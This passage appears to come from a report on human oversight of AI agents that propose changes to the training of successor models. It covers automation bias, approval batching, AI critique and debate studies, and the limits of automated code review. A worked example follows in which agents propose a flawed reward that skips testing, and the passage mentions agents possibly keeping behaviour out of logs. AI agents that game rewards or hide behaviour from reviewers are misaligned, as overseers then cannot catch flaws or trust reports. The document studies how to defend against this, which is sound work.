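The flight experiments showed that general training about automation bias offers limited protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists helping users form accurate expectations of a system's performance as a possible remedy. The research lead would therefore work through the company's past flawed proposals and learn which of the current agents' claims tend to be wrong. She would need new examples for each new model.

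Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention, teaching them to recognise fatigue and giving them work that keeps up their skills. Rotation makes most sense for repetitive approvals, where fatigue builds up. On large proposals, a newcomer may ask basic questions that everyone else has stopped asking, but won't know the system's history. A company could use two approvers for these, keeping one who knows the history and rotating the other.

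### Fewer and larger approvals

No company could do all of this for every code change. An approver with 40 hours and 200 requests has 12 minutes for each. If automatic checks handle 190 of them, she has four hours for each of the other ten.

Which ten she sees should depend on how much harm a mistake could do and how hard it would be to undo. Under Singapore's government framework for AI agents, for example, organisations should define checkpoints that need human approval. The four triggers it lists are high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits the user has set.

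Reversibility is easy to misjudge. A company can undo the effects of a new training reward by returning to an earlier checkpoint, but it will do so only if someone notices a flaw. Deleting a backup can't be undone, but people will soon discover that it is gone. If a rule required human approval only for actions that technically can't be undone, a person would review the deletion but not the new reward.

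Companies can also require fewer approvals as agents prove reliable. Evidence of that reliability should come from tests that include known flaws, not from a long list of approved proposals.

A harmful detail is easier to miss when one approval covers many changes. If a package contains 30 changes and each has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, independently of the others, the package has a 26% chance of containing at least one. An approver who has four hours to review the package has an average of eight minutes per change, and will probably spend most of the time on the changes that the summary discusses. The line that gives the bonus whether or not the model has tested its work could be among 29 routine changes to how the code loads data.

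Tao and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI writing assistants, which often list many suggestions and then ask whether to apply them all. Accepting all of them takes one click, but accepting only some means judging and clicking on each one. A package should therefore list every change to the reward, data mixture, evaluations and monitoring separately, and let the approver accept some and refuse others. Her approval should cover only the exact version she saw. Someone other than the agents should also decide which changes count as routine.

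### AI critiques and debate

An approver can also ask an AI system to help find flaws. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how such help affects people's judgement. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Without help, groups of three people were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The groups were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so anyone who always knew which to believe would have been right on 78%.

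People who had AI help were less likely to correct the model. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% when they saw up to three of its candidate answers with short reasons. On questions that it got right, their accuracy was 7.3 points higher with help. People with help also recognised fewer of the unsafe plans, 81.2% compared with 89.7%. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not prove that the help caused the differences. An earlier study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), also found that people who saw a model's verdict with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided people where the model was wrong.

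AI help seems to work better when people can check it easily. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met each requirement for a ruling against a defendant who had not responded. They caught most of the AI assistant's mistakes, and the gains from its correct advice outweighed the losses from its wrong advice. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking an answer took less effort than solving the task alone. An AI critique that points the research lead to a specific line of the reward code is therefore more useful than one that gives an overall verdict.

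These results also support keeping the human and AI verdicts separate at first. In Shi and colleagues' data, exactly one verdict was right on 28% of the questions, and following up those cases would have exposed over a third of Sonnet's mistakes. Automatic rules for choosing between the verdicts did no better on average than relying on whichever source was more accurate overall, so a disagreement is better treated as a reason to go back to the evidence.

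Another form of help is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. About half of the participants in Carro and colleagues' experiments began with a false belief about the technology in question. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but a single AI adviser arguing for one answer did not help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate raised accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

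The agents' proposal is much like the single adviser, so these experiments are a good reason to give the research lead a case against it. They are a weaker reason to rely on debate to settle the matter, because 57.6% is not far above chance when there are only two answers. AI critics also make mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that model-written critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but that the critics sometimes invent problems. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the combined reviews of two models matched only 56.7% of the planted errors.

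### What automated code review leaves out

Anthropic estimates that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents, but this estimate doesn't include false alarms. In the earlier example of a team with 320 changes a week, 16 of them flawed, catching a third would produce about five correct warnings. If the reviewer also flagged 10% of the sound changes, engineers would have to sort through about 30 false warnings and might start to ignore every warning, including the correct ones. The estimate also covers only bugs that caused a noticeable incident, and a reward that teaches a model to skip its checks may never cause one.

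More importantly, Anthropic's engineers had already missed every bug in the sample. The result therefore shows that an AI reviewer can add to human review. Showing that it can replace human review would require testing it on problems that people had caught.

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) reports such a test on instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. Human reviewers had raised 1,912 concerns that experts judged valid. Three AI reviewers, given the same changes and the full codebase, raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of those concerns. They commented more than people did on formatting and less on what was missing, untrue or out of date. The scoring was strict and gave the AI reviewers no credit for any other valid problems they found. Instruction files are also mostly prose, so AI reviewers may do better on ordinary code. In *On the limits and opportunities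 of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists compared human and AI reviews of papers, and several praised the AI reviewers for finding inconsistencies in the code.

Human reviewers also ask questions to understand a change. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), such questions made up 31% of human reviewers' comments on human-written code and 17% on agent-written code. AI reviewers mostly named a weakness and proposed a correction. If they take over reviewing, the code may improve, but no colleague will have learned how it works.

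### The case for AI review without people

The case for removing people from review is that AI does it better. An AI classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands Anthropic planted than people did, and people often worsen the decisions of a system that performs better than they do. An AI reviewer can also read every line and keep pace with the agents, so work doesn't wait for review.

Bodkin and colleagues describe an agenda by Lu and colleagues for fully automating AI research without human inspection. They also mention the startup Recursive, which uses automated review to detect models that game their rewards, and open-source projects that already run research loops in which nobody reviews the intermediate results.

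Recursive and Lu and colleagues both acknowledge that making this safe is an open research problem. Bodkin and colleagues conclude that there is no reason yet to accept AI review as adequate, and that people should remain responsible until someone presents a strong safety case for doing without them. They accept AI critiques as an aid to human review, but not as a substitute for human understanding.

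A supporter of automation could fairly answer that nobody has shown human review to be adequate either. For single commands and ordinary bugs, a company should use whichever reviewer catches more planted flaws. The argument is weaker for the reward used to train a successor, because there is no answer key for how much thoroughness to give up for speed, and so no way to score an AI reviewer on that choice. The AI reviewer may also miss the same problems the agents miss, and if no person understands the reward, nobody can tell when the reviewer has started to fail.

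### The successor proposal under a combined procedure

Using several procedures together doesn't guarantee that their benefits add up. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, people who answered both kinds of question did no better than those who answered one. It makes more sense to combine procedures that address different failures. For the proposal to train a successor, the work might look like this, with invented times:

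| Step | Who does it | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Read the reward code and the trial design, then write down a verdict and warning signs | Research lead | 4 |
| Read 48 random transcripts and 60 random practice tasks | Research lead | 6 |
| Do both steps with a fresh sample, without seeing the first verdict | Second approver | 10 |
| Write the case against the proposal | Colleague from another team | 8 |
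| Check the problems that AI reviewers flag | Research lead | 2 |
| Read the recommendation, compare verdicts and decide | All three, two hours each | 6 |

The total is 36 hours. The research lead's share is 14 hours, which fits into the three days that the company can give her.

At first, the software withholds the summary and the recommendation. The research lead sees from the code that the bonus rewards fewer steps whether or not the model tests its work. She writes that she will refuse approval if the model tested its work in fewer than 80% of attempts. She finds testing in 7 of her 48 transcripts. The second approver finds it in 8 of another 48, and both record a refusal.

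The colleague writing the case against the proposal talks to the engineer who remembers the earlier bonuses. The colleague also points out that the agents changed the reward and the data at the same time, so the trial can't show which change raised the pass rate. An AI reviewer finds practice tasks that closely match evaluation questions, and the research lead confirms the matches by reading the pairs.

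They read the agents' recommendation to proceed only after this. They refuse the package and ask for another trial, in which the model earns the bonus only if it has tested its work. The agents must also remove the matching tasks, and the second approver supplies evaluation questions that the agents have never seen. In the new trial, the model tests its work in 91% of attempts and takes 31 steps instead of 40. It answers as many of the new questions correctly as the current model does.

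The approvers spend another six hours each reading new samples. They then approve the first tenth of the run, which will halt automatically if the share of tested attempts falls below 80%. The decision has taken 48 hours of people's time, plus the computing time for a second trial. Six such decisions a year would take one person about seven working weeks.

Some flaws would still get through. A problem that affects 1% of attempts has a 62% chance of appearing in the 96 transcripts that the approvers first read between them, and one that affects 0.1% of attempts has a 9% chance. Reading transcripts can't reveal behaviour that appears only in a larger model, or anything that the agents managed to keep out of the logs. The approvers and the author of the case against may also share a mistaken belief about how rewards work. The company's leaders could undermine the procedure by treating the second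 trial as a delay to avoid next time, because the approvers may then start writing first verdicts that match the recommendation they expect.
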